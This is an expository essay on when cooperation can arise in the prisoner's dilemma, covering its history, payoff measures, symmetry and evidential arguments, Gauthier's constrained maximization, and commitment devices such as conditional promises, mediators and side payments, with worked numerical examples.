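# When Cooperation Can Arise in a Prisoner's Dilemma: Commitment, Vulnerability and Reputation

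## The prisoner's dilemma and two kinds of vulnerability

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Researchers in many disciplines use the game to model situations, from arms races to the funding of public goods, in which people who sensibly pursue their own goals end up worse off than they had to be. Much of the literature is about when the players would, or should, cooperate.

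### Origins

In January 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row for pennies. Flood and Dresher worked at the RAND Corporation, which had recruited mathematicians and other academics after the Second World War to study military strategy. They wanted to know whether people would settle on what is now called a Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium. This is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

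The equilibrium of their game was mutual defection in every round, which would have earned one player nothing over the hundred rounds and the other 50 cents. Steady cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar, respectively. The economist Alvin Roth (1993) reports in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* that the actual pair earned 40 and 65 cents, well above the equilibrium but well short of full cooperation. Flood (1958), in *Some Experimental Games*, suggested adding a "split-the-difference principle" to the usual theory. The mathematician John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, thought the experiment was a poor test of his idea because a hundred rounds against the same partner make one long game rather than a hundred short ones.

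Albert Tucker, a mathematician at Princeton, added the prisoners a few months later. He had seen the game on Dresher's blackboard and wanted a version that an audience of psychologists at Stanford could follow. *Does the Prisoner's Dilemma Refute the Coase Theorem?* (Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García, 2014) reprints the story from his one-page handout of May 1950. The police hold two men separately on a joint charge. If only one confesses, he gets a reward of one unit and the other pays a fine of two. If both confess, each pays a fine of one. If neither confesses, both go free.

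If a man expects his partner to stay silent, he is not fined if he stays silent too, and he collects a reward if he confesses. If he expects his partner to confess, he is fined two units if he stays silent and one if he confesses. Confessing is better either way, so both confess, and both pay a fine they could have avoided if both had stayed silent. Tucker titled the handout "A Two-Person Dilemma". The name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in 1957, in a textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

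### Payoffs, dominance and equilibrium

Four numbers describe the game from one player's side:

- T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator.
- R is the payoff for mutual cooperation.
- P is the payoff for mutual defection.
- S is the payoff for cooperating against a defector.

The letters stand for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. In Tucker's story, silence counts as cooperation with the other prisoner, so T = 1, R = 0, P = −1 and S = −2. The payoffs represent whatever the player cares about, which need not be selfish, so two charities with different causes can also be in a prisoner's dilemma.

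All the calculations use two versions of the game, which differ in one number. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| Game A | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Game B | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | −3, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, −3 | 1, 1 |

So T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1 in both games, while S is 0 in Game A and −3 in Game B.

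If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting in either game, so defecting is better by 2. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting in either game. Cooperating would get Row 0 in Game A and −3 in Game B, so defecting is better by 1 in Game A and by 4 in Game B. Because defection is better for Row whatever Column does, game theorists say that it *strictly dominates* cooperation. The tables are symmetric, so the same holds for Column. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

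The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that each player needs to know only his own payoffs to reach this conclusion. He need not know what the other player wants, or even whether the other player is rational. This is partly why the argument is so hard to rebut. Better information about the other player's likely move does not help, because no belief about that move makes cooperation the better choice. This assumes that the other player's move does not depend on one's own, which some philosophers dispute.

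Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in either game, meaning the only outcome from which neither player gains by switching alone. From mutual cooperation, either player gains 2 by defecting. If only one player cooperates, that player gains 1 in Game A or 4 in Game B by defecting. From mutual defection, a player who switches alone falls from 1 to 0 in Game A, or from 1 to −3 in Game B. An equilibrium can still be worse for everyone than another outcome in the same table.

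Many authors add one more condition, 2R > T + S, which ensures that players earn less by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round. In Game A, taking turns would give each player 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5. In Game B, it would give each player 5 and −3, an average of 1. Both games meet the condition, because steady cooperation gives each player 3 per round.

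### Playing once and playing again

Everything so far concerns a *one-shot* game, in which the players meet once and nothing that happens afterwards depends on what they chose. In a *repeated* game, the same two players meet over many rounds, and each can see what the other did in earlier rounds.

Nash pointed out in his comments on the RAND experiment, which Roth quotes at length, that repetition changes what a strategy is. In a game of many rounds, a strategy is a complete plan of action that includes reactions to the other player's earlier moves. One such plan is to cooperate until the partner defects and then always defect. Against a partner who follows this plan, a player who defects in the first round gains once but loses the partner's cooperation in every remaining round, so permanent defection is no longer the best reply to every strategy.

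In theory, a known last round undermines this. In round 100 of a hundred-round game, the players have no later round in which to reward or punish each other, so both defect. Their choices in round 99 therefore can't affect round 100, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Nash accepted this argument for the hundred-round game, but added that a hundred rounds are too many for people to reason all the way through, and that the conditional plan is an equilibrium if the stopping point is uncertain. He also suggested that experimenters could approximate the one-shot game by rotating partners and telling nobody what anyone chose until all the trials were over.

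### Measuring the incentives

Raw payoffs are awkward to compare across games, because the units are arbitrary. If someone doubles every number in a table, or adds ten to each, the players face the same choice as before. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of laboratory experiments, therefore put every prisoner's dilemma on one scale. They subtract P from each payoff and divide by R − P, the amount that each player gains when both cooperate instead of both defecting. Mutual defection is then worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1, and two numbers describe the rest:

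g = (T − R) / (R − P)

l = (P − S) / (R − P)

The numerator of g is the *temptation*, T − R, which is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. The numerator of l is what a cooperator loses if the partner defects, compared with mutual defection. In both Game A and Game B, the denominator is 3 − 1 = 2 and g is (5 − 3)/2 = 1, but l is (1 − 0)/2 = 0.5 in Game A and (1 − (−3))/2 = 2 in Game B.

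The historical games fit on the same scale. RAND's game was lopsided, so its two players get a line each.

| | T | R | P | S | g | l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Game B | 5 | 3 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| Tucker's prisoners | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| RAND, row player (cents) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| RAND, column player (cents) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

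Game B is the game that Flood and Dresher gave their row player, in different units. Multiplying his payoffs by four and adding one gives 5, 3, 1 and −3.

Defection dominates for any positive l, so it dominates in both Game A and Game B. But the size of l does seem to affect how people play. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects, and found that cooperation in the opening round falls as either g or l rises. In subjects' seventh game, each additional unit of g was associated with about 12 percentage points less cooperation, and each additional unit of l with about 8 points less. Taken at face value, the 1.5-unit difference in l between Game A and Game B would correspond to a difference of about 13 points in cooperation. This estimate is rough, because the pool mixes one-shot games with repeated ones and the calculation treats an average effect as linear. The direction is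 clear enough, though, and l also appears in several of the conditions for cooperation discussed later.

### Exploitation and retaliation

People who write about cooperation often say that it involves vulnerability. The word can mean two quite different things.

*Exposure to exploitation* is P − S, the loss a cooperator suffers if the partner defects, compared with mutual defection. It is 1 in Game A and 4 in Game B. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. Each would most like to end up with both caps. Each decides whether to hand over a cap or keep it. If Bill hands his over and Rose keeps hers, he ends up with no cap, so his exposure is the value to him of the blue cap.

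The example also shows that l is large when a trade offers little improvement over keeping what one has, because the possible loss is then large relative to the gain. If each of them values their own cap at V and the other's at kV, with k above 1, then P = V, R = kV, S = 0 and T = V + kV. Bill's exposure is V and the gain from a completed swap is (k − 1)V, so l is 1/(k − 1). In this kind of exchange, g equals l. If Bill likes the red cap twice as much as the blue one, l is 1. If he likes it only 1.5 times as much, l is 2, as in Game B.

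*Exposure to retaliation* is what a player stands to lose through others' responses if he defects, whether immediately, later, or by forfeiting something he put at risk beforehand. A fishmonger who sells bad fish to a regular customer keeps the price of one fish but loses her custom for good. If he sells it to a tourist on the last day of her holiday, he loses nothing. The two buyers are equally exposed to exploitation, since each may pay for a fish she cannot eat, but the fishmonger has more to lose by cheating the regular customer.

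The payoff table shows exposure to exploitation but not exposure to retaliation. Exposure to exploitation is above zero in every strict prisoner's dilemma, because the definition requires P > S. Exposure to retaliation is zero in a one-shot game with no contract, deposit or onlooker, and this holds for both Game A and Game B.

Exposure to exploitation also discourages cooperation, whereas exposure to retaliation encourages it by making defection less rewarding. In going from Game A to Game B, a player becomes four times as exposed to exploitation and, if anything, has less reason to cooperate. But suppose that in either game anyone who defected could expect to lose 3 through other people's reactions. Defecting against a cooperator would then yield 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from cooperating, so it would no longer be tempting.

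Removing a player's exposure to exploitation is not enough to escape the dilemma either. If S is raised to equal P, a cooperator loses nothing when the partner defects. But defection still gives a higher payoff against a cooperator and now gives the same payoff against a defector, so a self-interested player still has no reason to cooperate.

Much confusion comes from treating the two kinds of vulnerability as one. "Cooperation requires vulnerability" may mean that a cooperator must risk being cheated by the partner, or that a would-be cheat must have something to lose. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other, and whether either is true depends on what makes cooperation possible. The distinction also matters for advice. A player who simply lowers her guard becomes easier to exploit without giving her partner any new reason to behave well, while one who gives a third party a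 deposit that she forfeits if she defects gives her partner a reason to trust her.

To find out whether cooperation can hold in a particular case, it makes sense to ask first whether reasoning alone can justify cooperating in a single play, with no contract, deposit or future interaction, because this assumes the least. If it cannot, the next questions are whether the players can make binding promises and then whether they can post bonds large enough to matter. Players that are computer programs may have another way to cooperate, since each may be able to read the other's code before choosing. The last questions are whether the same two players will meet again often enough and, where partners change, how much a new partner can learn about a player's past.

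## Checking whether reasoning alone can justify cooperation in a single play

A payoff table describes a prisoner's dilemma only if its numbers cover everything the players care about. The numbers usually represent money or years in prison, but a player may also care what happens to the other player. So it helps to check that the players' real preferences match the table before asking whether reasoning can justify cooperation.

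### When caring about the partner changes the game

Suppose each player values an outcome at their own payoff plus w times the partner's payoff. A selfish player has w = 0, and a player who cares equally about both payoffs has w = 1. With w = 0.5, mutual cooperation in Game A is worth 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 to each player, while defecting against a cooperator is worth 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

| Value to a player with w = 0.5 | Game A, partner cooperates | Game A, partner defects | Game B, partner cooperates | Game B, partner defects |
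|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Neither game is a prisoner's dilemma any more. In Game A, this player does best by doing the opposite of what her partner does, which makes it a version of chicken. In Game B, she does best by doing the same as her partner, which makes it a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria of a stag hunt. This player should cooperate only if she thinks her partner is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate.

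In general, cooperating with a cooperator is better when w exceeds (T − R)/(R − S), and cooperating with a defector is better when w exceeds (P − S)/(T − P). For Game A these thresholds are 2/3 and 1/4, so defection still dominates when w is below 1/4 and cooperation dominates when it is above 2/3. For Game B the thresholds are 1/3 and 1. Players need less concern for their partner to refrain from exploiting a cooperator, because the victim loses 6 rather than 3, but they need much more to accept being exploited.

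So a kind person who cooperates in Game A hasn't refuted the dominance argument, because her payoffs are different and the argument doesn't apply to them. A simple test is to ask a player what she would do if she were certain her partner would cooperate. If she would cooperate too, purely because she prefers that outcome, she isn't in a prisoner's dilemma.

Some experimental subjects probably fail this test. *Empathy in One-Shot Prisoner Dilemma* (2017) reports a correlation between players' choices in a single play and their measured empathy. We would expect this if some of them were playing a different game from the one the experimenter intended, although we can't infer from a correlation how large their w was.

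### The standard case for defection

Now suppose the payoffs do capture everything. Defection then dominates, and Row's belief about what Column will do affects only how much Row expects to gain by defecting. If Row thinks Column will cooperate with probability q, that expected gain is 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q in Game A and 2q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 2q in Game B.

Two "irrational" players do better than two "rational" ones, getting 3 each instead of 1, because each irrational player has a more generous partner. The higher payoff is an obvious objection to calling defection rational, but neither irrational player would have lost anything by defecting.

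The economist Ken Binmore is among the firmest defenders of this view. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes his warning against assuming that opponents reason as one does. He compares a player who relies on this assumption to a bridge expert who usually loses but explains that he would have won if his opponents had played correctly. He thinks rational play should include "the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents".

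Binmore and Robert Sugden also object to treating the game as a model of a *problem* of cooperation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium of a true prisoner's dilemma, so any such problem would be unsolvable, and that people who do cooperate must be playing some other game, perhaps a stag hunt. Anyone who claims to have solved the prisoner's dilemma should therefore be able to identify the payoff or option that has changed, or the step in the dominance argument that is wrong.

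### The argument from symmetry

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist, thought there was a wrong step. In the 1960s he argued that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate even in a single play. The argument runs as follows:

1. Both players are fully rational, and both know this.
2. They face the same table, so whatever reasons one has, the other has too.
3. They will therefore make the same choice.
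4. That leaves mutual cooperation and mutual defection as the only possible outcomes.
5. Mutual cooperation is better for each of them, so each should cooperate.

J. V. Howard, whose version Barasz and colleagues quote, compares the players to two good students who calculate the same sum and necessarily get the same answer. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this style of reasoning *superrationality*. He held that it is enough for the players to know that they have similar cognitive abilities, a claim that Barasz and colleagues call controversial, "to say the least".

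If both students are good at arithmetic, both will write 12 when the answer is 12. But if one of them wrote 13, the other would still write 12, and the first would have made a mistake. In the same way, steps 1 to 3 establish that two rational players will choose alike, but not what they will choose. If defection is the rational choice, both will defect. To get to step 5, Row needs the further claim that if he cooperated, Column would too, and nothing in the first three steps supports that claim.

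The argument also depends on a player being very certain about the other player's reasoning. Someone who knows only that her partner is intelligent and sees the same table can't be sure that he finds the symmetry argument convincing, because many intelligent people don't.

### A similar partner as evidence

A more careful version of the argument treats my choice as evidence, not proof, of what my partner will do. If he thinks much as I do, then finding myself about to cooperate is a reason to expect him to cooperate too. *Evidential decision theory* is the view that one should choose the action that, taken as evidence, gives one the best expectations, whether or not it causes the good result.

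How similar does the partner have to be? Let p be the probability that the partner's choice matches one's own, whichever it is. Then:

Expected payoff from cooperating = pR + (1 − p)S

Expected payoff from defecting = pP + (1 − p)T

Cooperating gives the higher figure when p(R − P) > (1 − p)(T − S), which rearranges to

p > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P))

In Game A, T − S is 5 and R − P is 2, so p must exceed 5/7, or about 71%. In Game B, T − S is 8, so p must exceed 8/10, or 80%. If the partner is 90% likely to match, a player of Game A expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting.

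The same threshold equals (1 + g + l)/(2 + g + l). It is always above one half, because g and l are both positive in a prisoner's dilemma, and it rises with the temptation and the exposure to exploitation. This is one sense in which Game B is harder than Game A, even for a player who accepts evidential reasoning.

This formula depends on how much less likely the partner is to cooperate if one defects, though it is easy to put in his overall chance of cooperating by mistake. A partner who cooperates 90% of the time with everybody is very trustworthy, but his choice does not depend on one's own. Suppose that, in Game A, another partner is 90% likely to cooperate if one cooperates and 30% likely if one defects. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and defecting has one of 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2. If the second probability rises from 30% to 50%, the expected payoff of defecting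 rises to 3 and defecting becomes the better choice, although the partner is now more cooperative.

The standard reply comes from *causal decision theory*, which holds that one should choose the action that would bring about the best expected result. Row's choice doesn't influence Column's, even if the players are so alike that their choices are correlated. If the moves are causally independent, the probability that Column would cooperate if Row did equals the probability that Column cooperates, so Row's expected gains from defecting are again 1 + q and 4 − 2q.

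Philosophers have had much the same argument over Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick made famous. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. A player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put in the million if and only if he predicted that the player would take only the opaque box. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, yet people who take only the opaque box tend to get the million. David Lewis argued that a prisoner's dilemma between similar players is two Newcomb problems side by side, in which each player's choice determines whether the other's opaque box contains the million. Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez have argued that the two puzzles differ in important ways.

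Even if Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma share the same logic, their usual payoffs differ. With Newcomb's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma (T = 1,001,000, R = 1,000,000, P = 1,000 and S = 0), the matching threshold is only 50.05%, so a predictor slightly better than chance would be enough. Game A requires much greater similarity because the temptation to defect is as large as the gain from cooperating. The appeal of taking one box therefore doesn't show that the same reasoning supports cooperation in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

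The evidential argument is strongest when the partner is an exact replica who must do whatever one does. The outcomes worth 5 and 0 then can't occur, so it seems odd to defect on the grounds that 5 is more than 3. A causal decision theorist will say that one still doesn't control the replica's choice and that, whatever that choice is, one does better by defecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that each view still has committed defenders despite all the technical work on such cases.

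The dispute may matter less than it seems for two human strangers, though. If a player believes the chance of a match is at most 71% in Game A or 80% in Game B, and his beliefs fit the simple model above, he should defect under both theories. The theories give different answers for very close copies, such as two instances of the same computer program, which is why the question also comes up for language models that receive information about how similar they are.

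### Whether people respond to similarity

Ilan Fischer, of the University of Haifa, turned the matching calculation into a theory of how people behave, which he calls *subjective expected relative similarity*. Each player estimates how similar the partner is and cooperates if the estimate exceeds the threshold for the game. Two players may disagree about how similar they are, and either may be wrong. A player of Game A who puts the similarity at 75% will cooperate, but if the true figure is 60%, then by the theory's own calculation she can expect only 1.8 from cooperating, against 2.6 from defecting.

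In one experiment, Fischer tested 215 undergraduates with two payoff tables and two levels of induced similarity. These are the shares who cooperated:

| Threshold of the game | Low similarity | High similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 33% | 59% |
| 0.80 | 25% | 34% |

The higher threshold is the same as Game B's, and the lower one is a little below Game A's. Cooperation rose with similarity in both games and was higher in the game with the lower threshold. Another manipulation of perceived similarity raised cooperation from 67% to 80% in a game with a lower threshold and from 40% to 70% in one with a higher threshold.

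The difference between the two games is weak evidence for the theory. The threshold depends only on g + l, so a game with a lower threshold must have a smaller temptation, a smaller exposure to exploitation, or both, relative to the gain from cooperation. Lower values of either were already associated with more cooperation in Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data, and a large loss can deter people who never think about similarity. The effect of similarity itself is better evidence, but it has two explanations. People may expect a similar partner to choose as they do, or they may care more about someone who resembles them. If they care more, similarity raises w, and the players' real payoffs again differ from those in the table. Real twins cooperate with each other more often than strangers do, but the same two explanations apply, and there seems to be no suggestion that twins cooperate because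 they reason about replicas.

### Gauthier's constrained maximization

The philosopher David Gauthier asked what kind of person it is advantageous to be, rather than which action is best.

Both players still defect when one sees the other's move before choosing. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain if both helped with both harvests, but the farmer whose corn ripens second expects that his neighbor won't return the favor once the first crop is in. So he doesn't help with the first harvest, his neighbor doesn't help with the second, and both lose their crops. In Game A, a second mover who has seen the first cooperate still gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. The first mover foresees this and defects, because he prefers 1 to 0.

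Gauthier's proposal therefore works only if players can see each other's dispositions before anyone acts. A *straightforward maximizer* always takes the action with the best payoff, so he defects. A *constrained maximizer* cooperates with anyone she expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. If dispositions are fully visible, two constrained maximizers get 3 each in Game A, while a straightforward maximizer gets 1 against everyone he meets, because nobody will cooperate with him. If dispositions are invisible, a straightforward maximizer can exploit constrained maximizers as easily as they can cooperate with each other, so constrained maximizers lose their advantage. Gauthier thought people are "translucent", meaning that their dispositions are partly visible.

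How translucent do they have to be? Suppose that everyone has a 10% chance of misreading a partner, and that two players' mistakes are independent. When two constrained maximizers meet in Game A:

- Both read correctly with probability 0.81, and each gets 3.
- One reads correctly and the other doesn't with probability 0.18. The one who was right cooperates and gets 0, and the other defects and gets 5.
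- Both misread with probability 0.01, and each gets 1.

A constrained maximizer therefore expects 0.81 × 3 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.89 from meeting another constrained maximizer, and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from meeting a straightforward maximizer. A straightforward maximizer expects 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 from meeting a constrained maximizer, and 1 from meeting another straightforward maximizer.

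If a fraction r of the population are constrained maximizers, being one is worth 0.9 + 1.99r and being a straightforward maximizer is worth 1 + 0.4r. The constrained disposition pays when r is above 0.1/1.59, or about 6%. Repeating the calculation gives the smallest share of constrained maximizers at which it pays to be one:

| Chance of misreading a partner | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 25% |
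| 20% | 17% | 63% |
| 30% | 42% | never |

When people read each other well, constrained maximizers in Game A can do better than straightforward maximizers even if they are a small minority. The share needed rises quickly as misreading becomes more common. Once the chance of misreading passes about 37% in Game A, or 27% in Game B, a straightforward maximizer does better even if everyone else is a constrained maximizer. The limit is lower in Game B only because a player who trusts wrongly loses 4 there instead of 1.

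This calculation treats the chance of misreading as fixed, which favours Gauthier's argument. But a straightforward maximizer would benefit just as much from looking like a constrained one. Suppose he practises until he can fool a share f of the constrained maximizers he meets. In Game A he then expects 1 + 4f from each of them. If nearly everyone else is a constrained maximizer with a 10% chance of misreading honest partners, the constrained maximizers expect 2.89, so faking pays once f is above 47%. Gauthier's argument therefore requires that people can spot those who are trying to deceive them, which is considerably harder than recognizing those who aren't.

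Evidence suggests that people don't rely much on reading character. John Orbell and Robyn Dawes ran experiments in which giving players the option not to play raised average earnings. Those who would have cooperated if forced to play did better with the option, apparently because they were readier to enter games in which their partners would cooperate too. Orbell and Dawes concluded that the players expected cooperation because they were inclined to cooperate themselves, not because they could discern what their partners were like, so the result doesn't give Gauthier the support it seems to.

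Even a player whose disposition to cooperate is perfectly visible may have a reason to defect at the moment of choice. Suppose Row is sincerely disposed to cooperate, and Column has seen this and is about to cooperate. Row can now gain 2 by defecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why either player should expect the other to carry out an intention when there is a benefit in ignoring it. Gauthier answers that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. But this doesn't hold in general. If someone paid me a fortune to develop a fear of spiders, it might be rational to accept, but it still wouldn't be rational to run away from a harmless one.

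Gauthier could reply that the constrained maximizer won't change her mind at the last moment. If so, she has acquired something very like a binding commitment. Her disposition rules out defection, and her partner can see this and act accordingly. That would be a good reason to cooperate, but it depends on a restriction that her partner can verify, which Games A and B don't provide. It is also unclear how two such players get started, since each waits to learn what the other would do. Peter Danielson addressed this by writing programs that could read other programs and cooperate with copies of themselves.

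### What people actually do

People often cooperate in single plays, whether or not they should. In Fischer's experiment with the 215 students, between 25% and 59% cooperated, depending on the payoffs and on how similar the partner seemed. If the students had followed dominance reasoning alone, none would have cooperated.

Some higher cooperation rates come from games that aren't single plays. In *Cooperative Behavior in the Ultimatum Game and Prisoner’s Dilemma*, 200 participants could split or steal a pot of money in a game of several rounds with a computer avatar. In the first round, 72% cooperated. But players have reason to start well when more rounds will follow, and just 14% split the money every time. Participants defected most when they had contributed more to the pot than their opponent, and least when both had contributed the same amount. A sense of fairness, which a table listing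 only money leaves out, would explain this.

These rates show that the dominance argument predicts human behavior poorly when the payoffs are modest sums of money, but they don't show that the argument is invalid. Subjects may care about their partners, dislike feeling greedy, or bring habits from a life in which most encounters have consequences. To show that a subject rationally cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma, an experimenter would have to establish that she preferred the outcome in which she alone defected, but cooperated anyway.

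The philosopher Martin Peterson has suggested that some games that look like single plays may be repeated. On his view, the real players may be competing parts of the same person, which meet again whenever that person faces a similar choice, even if every outside partner is new. The idea is speculative for individuals but easier to accept for a government or a company, whose departments argue over one decision after another.

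Evolution could also produce cooperators without anyone reasoning that they should cooperate. Morozov and Feigel (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner’s Dilemma*, report that high levels of cooperation can evolve without genetic relatedness, spatial structure or explicit reciprocity. Their model requires only that an organism's willingness to cooperate varies with the opponent, for example with its appearance or behavior. But they add that the mechanism depends on consistent recognition of opponents over multiple encounters. It therefore can't work between strangers who meet only once. Also, a result about which traits spread through a population doesn't give a player of Game A any reason to turn down the extra 2.

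## Making promises binding with contracts and mediators

Gauthier's constrained maximizer can cooperate safely only if her partner can check that she won't change her mind. A contract or a mediator can make that check possible. Both are forms of *credible commitment*, a restriction on a player's later choice, or a change in its payoffs, that the other player can observe and has reason to believe.

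### Talk and one-sided promises

Suppose Row and Column talk before a single play of Game A, and each promises to cooperate. The promises don't change the payoffs, so defection still dominates. Each should therefore break the promise and expect the other to do the same.

Promises can affect how people act even when nobody can enforce them. The economists Casari and Cason ran an experiment in which a strong player could offer a weak one a bonus. Unenforceable offers doubled the rate at which both players made a high effort, compared with a baseline without offers, partly by helping the players coordinate. The strong players usually offered to split the gains equally, but they paid the promised amount only about a quarter of the time, so most weak players who relied on an offer didn't get the bonus they expected. Enforceable contracts more than tripled the rate of the most efficient outcome.

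The economist Thomas Schelling made self-binding a central idea in the study of conflict and bargaining. He argued that a person can gain by giving up options, because other people then respond to the options he has left. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has less reason to expect an attack to drive it off.

The effect of a commitment depends heavily on which option the player gives up. If Row binds himself to cooperate whatever happens, Column can get 3 by cooperating or 5 by defecting. She defects, and Row gets 0 in Game A or −3 in Game B, when he would have got 1 without any commitment. The promise fails because Column fully believes it and so has nothing to fear from defecting.

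### Cooperating if and only if the partner does

Row does much better by making a binding promise to cooperate if Column cooperates and to defect if she defects. Column can then get 3 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, so she cooperates. Neither player can now get 5 or 0, so neither the temptation to exploit Row nor the risk of being exploited affects her choice. She only has to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The promise therefore works as well in Game B as in Game A, and only one player has to make it.

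Row must know what Column has done before he acts, or use a device that responds to her choice on his behalf. Column must also believe that Row can't back out, because once she has cooperated he would gain 2 by defecting. Hume's farmers have this problem. If the farmer whose corn ripens first could sign an enforceable contract to repay the help he receives, his neighbor could safely help him.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from busy traffic. One driver wants to cross several lanes, and another is willing to make room, but only if the first commits to moving along instead of staying in the second driver's lane. Without that commitment, the second driver may not make room, although both would prefer the first to cross.

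If both players make conditional promises, each promising only to do what the other does, they can keep those promises by both cooperating or by both defecting. Something else must therefore determine whether they cooperate.

### Delegating to a mediator

A *mediator*, in the sense introduced by the game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz, is a third party who can choose for the players. As *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of devices for sustaining cooperation, describes it, each player may delegate the choice to the mediator or keep it. The mediator sees who has delegated and chooses for those players only, following a plan that everyone knows in advance.

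Suppose the mediator's plan is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. In Game A there are four cases:

- If both delegate, the mediator cooperates for both, and each gets 3.
- If only Row delegates, the mediator defects for him. Column gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so she defects, and each gets 1.
- If only Column delegates, the mediator defects for her. Row does best by defecting too, and each gets 1.
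- If neither delegates, they play the ordinary Game A and get 1 each by defecting.

Row's payoffs show why delegating is attractive:

| Row's payoff in Game A | Column delegates | Column cooperates on her own | Column defects on her own |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Cooperate on his own** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect on his own** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better by 2 if Column delegates too. The same holds in Game B, because the mediator never leaves a delegator cooperating with a defector. The mediator doesn't need to fine anyone or control a player who doesn't delegate.

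But if Row expects Column to defect on her own, he gets 1 whether he delegates or not, so it is also an equilibrium for both to ignore the mediator. This matters more if the mediator charges a fee. If delegating costs 0.5 whatever Column does, Row should delegate only if he thinks she is more than 25% likely to delegate too. With a fee above 2, he shouldn't delegate at all.

Mediators can help in many games besides this one. Tewolde and colleagues show that whenever every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the game, a suitable mediator or a suitable contract can support that outcome in equilibrium. Their everyday example of delegation is a navigation system that coordinates the routes of the drivers who follow it.

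The players have to trust the mediator. If it broke its plan and cooperated for Row when only he had delegated, Column could exploit him just as if he had cooperated on his own.

### Paying the partner to cooperate

Players can change the payoffs instead of handing over their choices. *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed* (Varian, 1994) describes a family of two-stage mechanisms that let them do this themselves. In a simple version for the prisoner's dilemma, each player first makes a binding offer to pay the other for cooperating. Both see the offers and then choose whether to cooperate or defect.

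If each offers an amount H, Game A becomes:

| Game A with payments | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | H, 5 − H |
| **Row defects** | 5 − H, H | 1, 1 |

The payments cancel out when both cooperate. When Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − H by defecting, so he has no reason to defect if H is at least 2, the size of the temptation. When Column defects, Row gets H by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is at least as good if H is at least 1, the size of his exposure to exploitation. Any payment above 2 therefore makes cooperation strictly dominant.

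In Game B the temptation is still 2, but the exposure to exploitation is 4. A payment between 2 and 4 turns the game into a stag hunt, and only a payment above 4 makes cooperation dominant.

The players also have to be willing to offer enough. If Row cooperates in Game A, Column's cooperation raises Row's payoff from 0 to 3, so Row gains even after paying 2 for it. An offer below 2 wouldn't secure Column's cooperation, and once Column is ready to cooperate, Row gains nothing by offering more. *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner’s Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2005) gives the range of payments that can support cooperation if the players reason correctly at both stages. Applied here, its conditions require exactly 2 from each player in Game A and allow anything from 2 to 4 in Game B.

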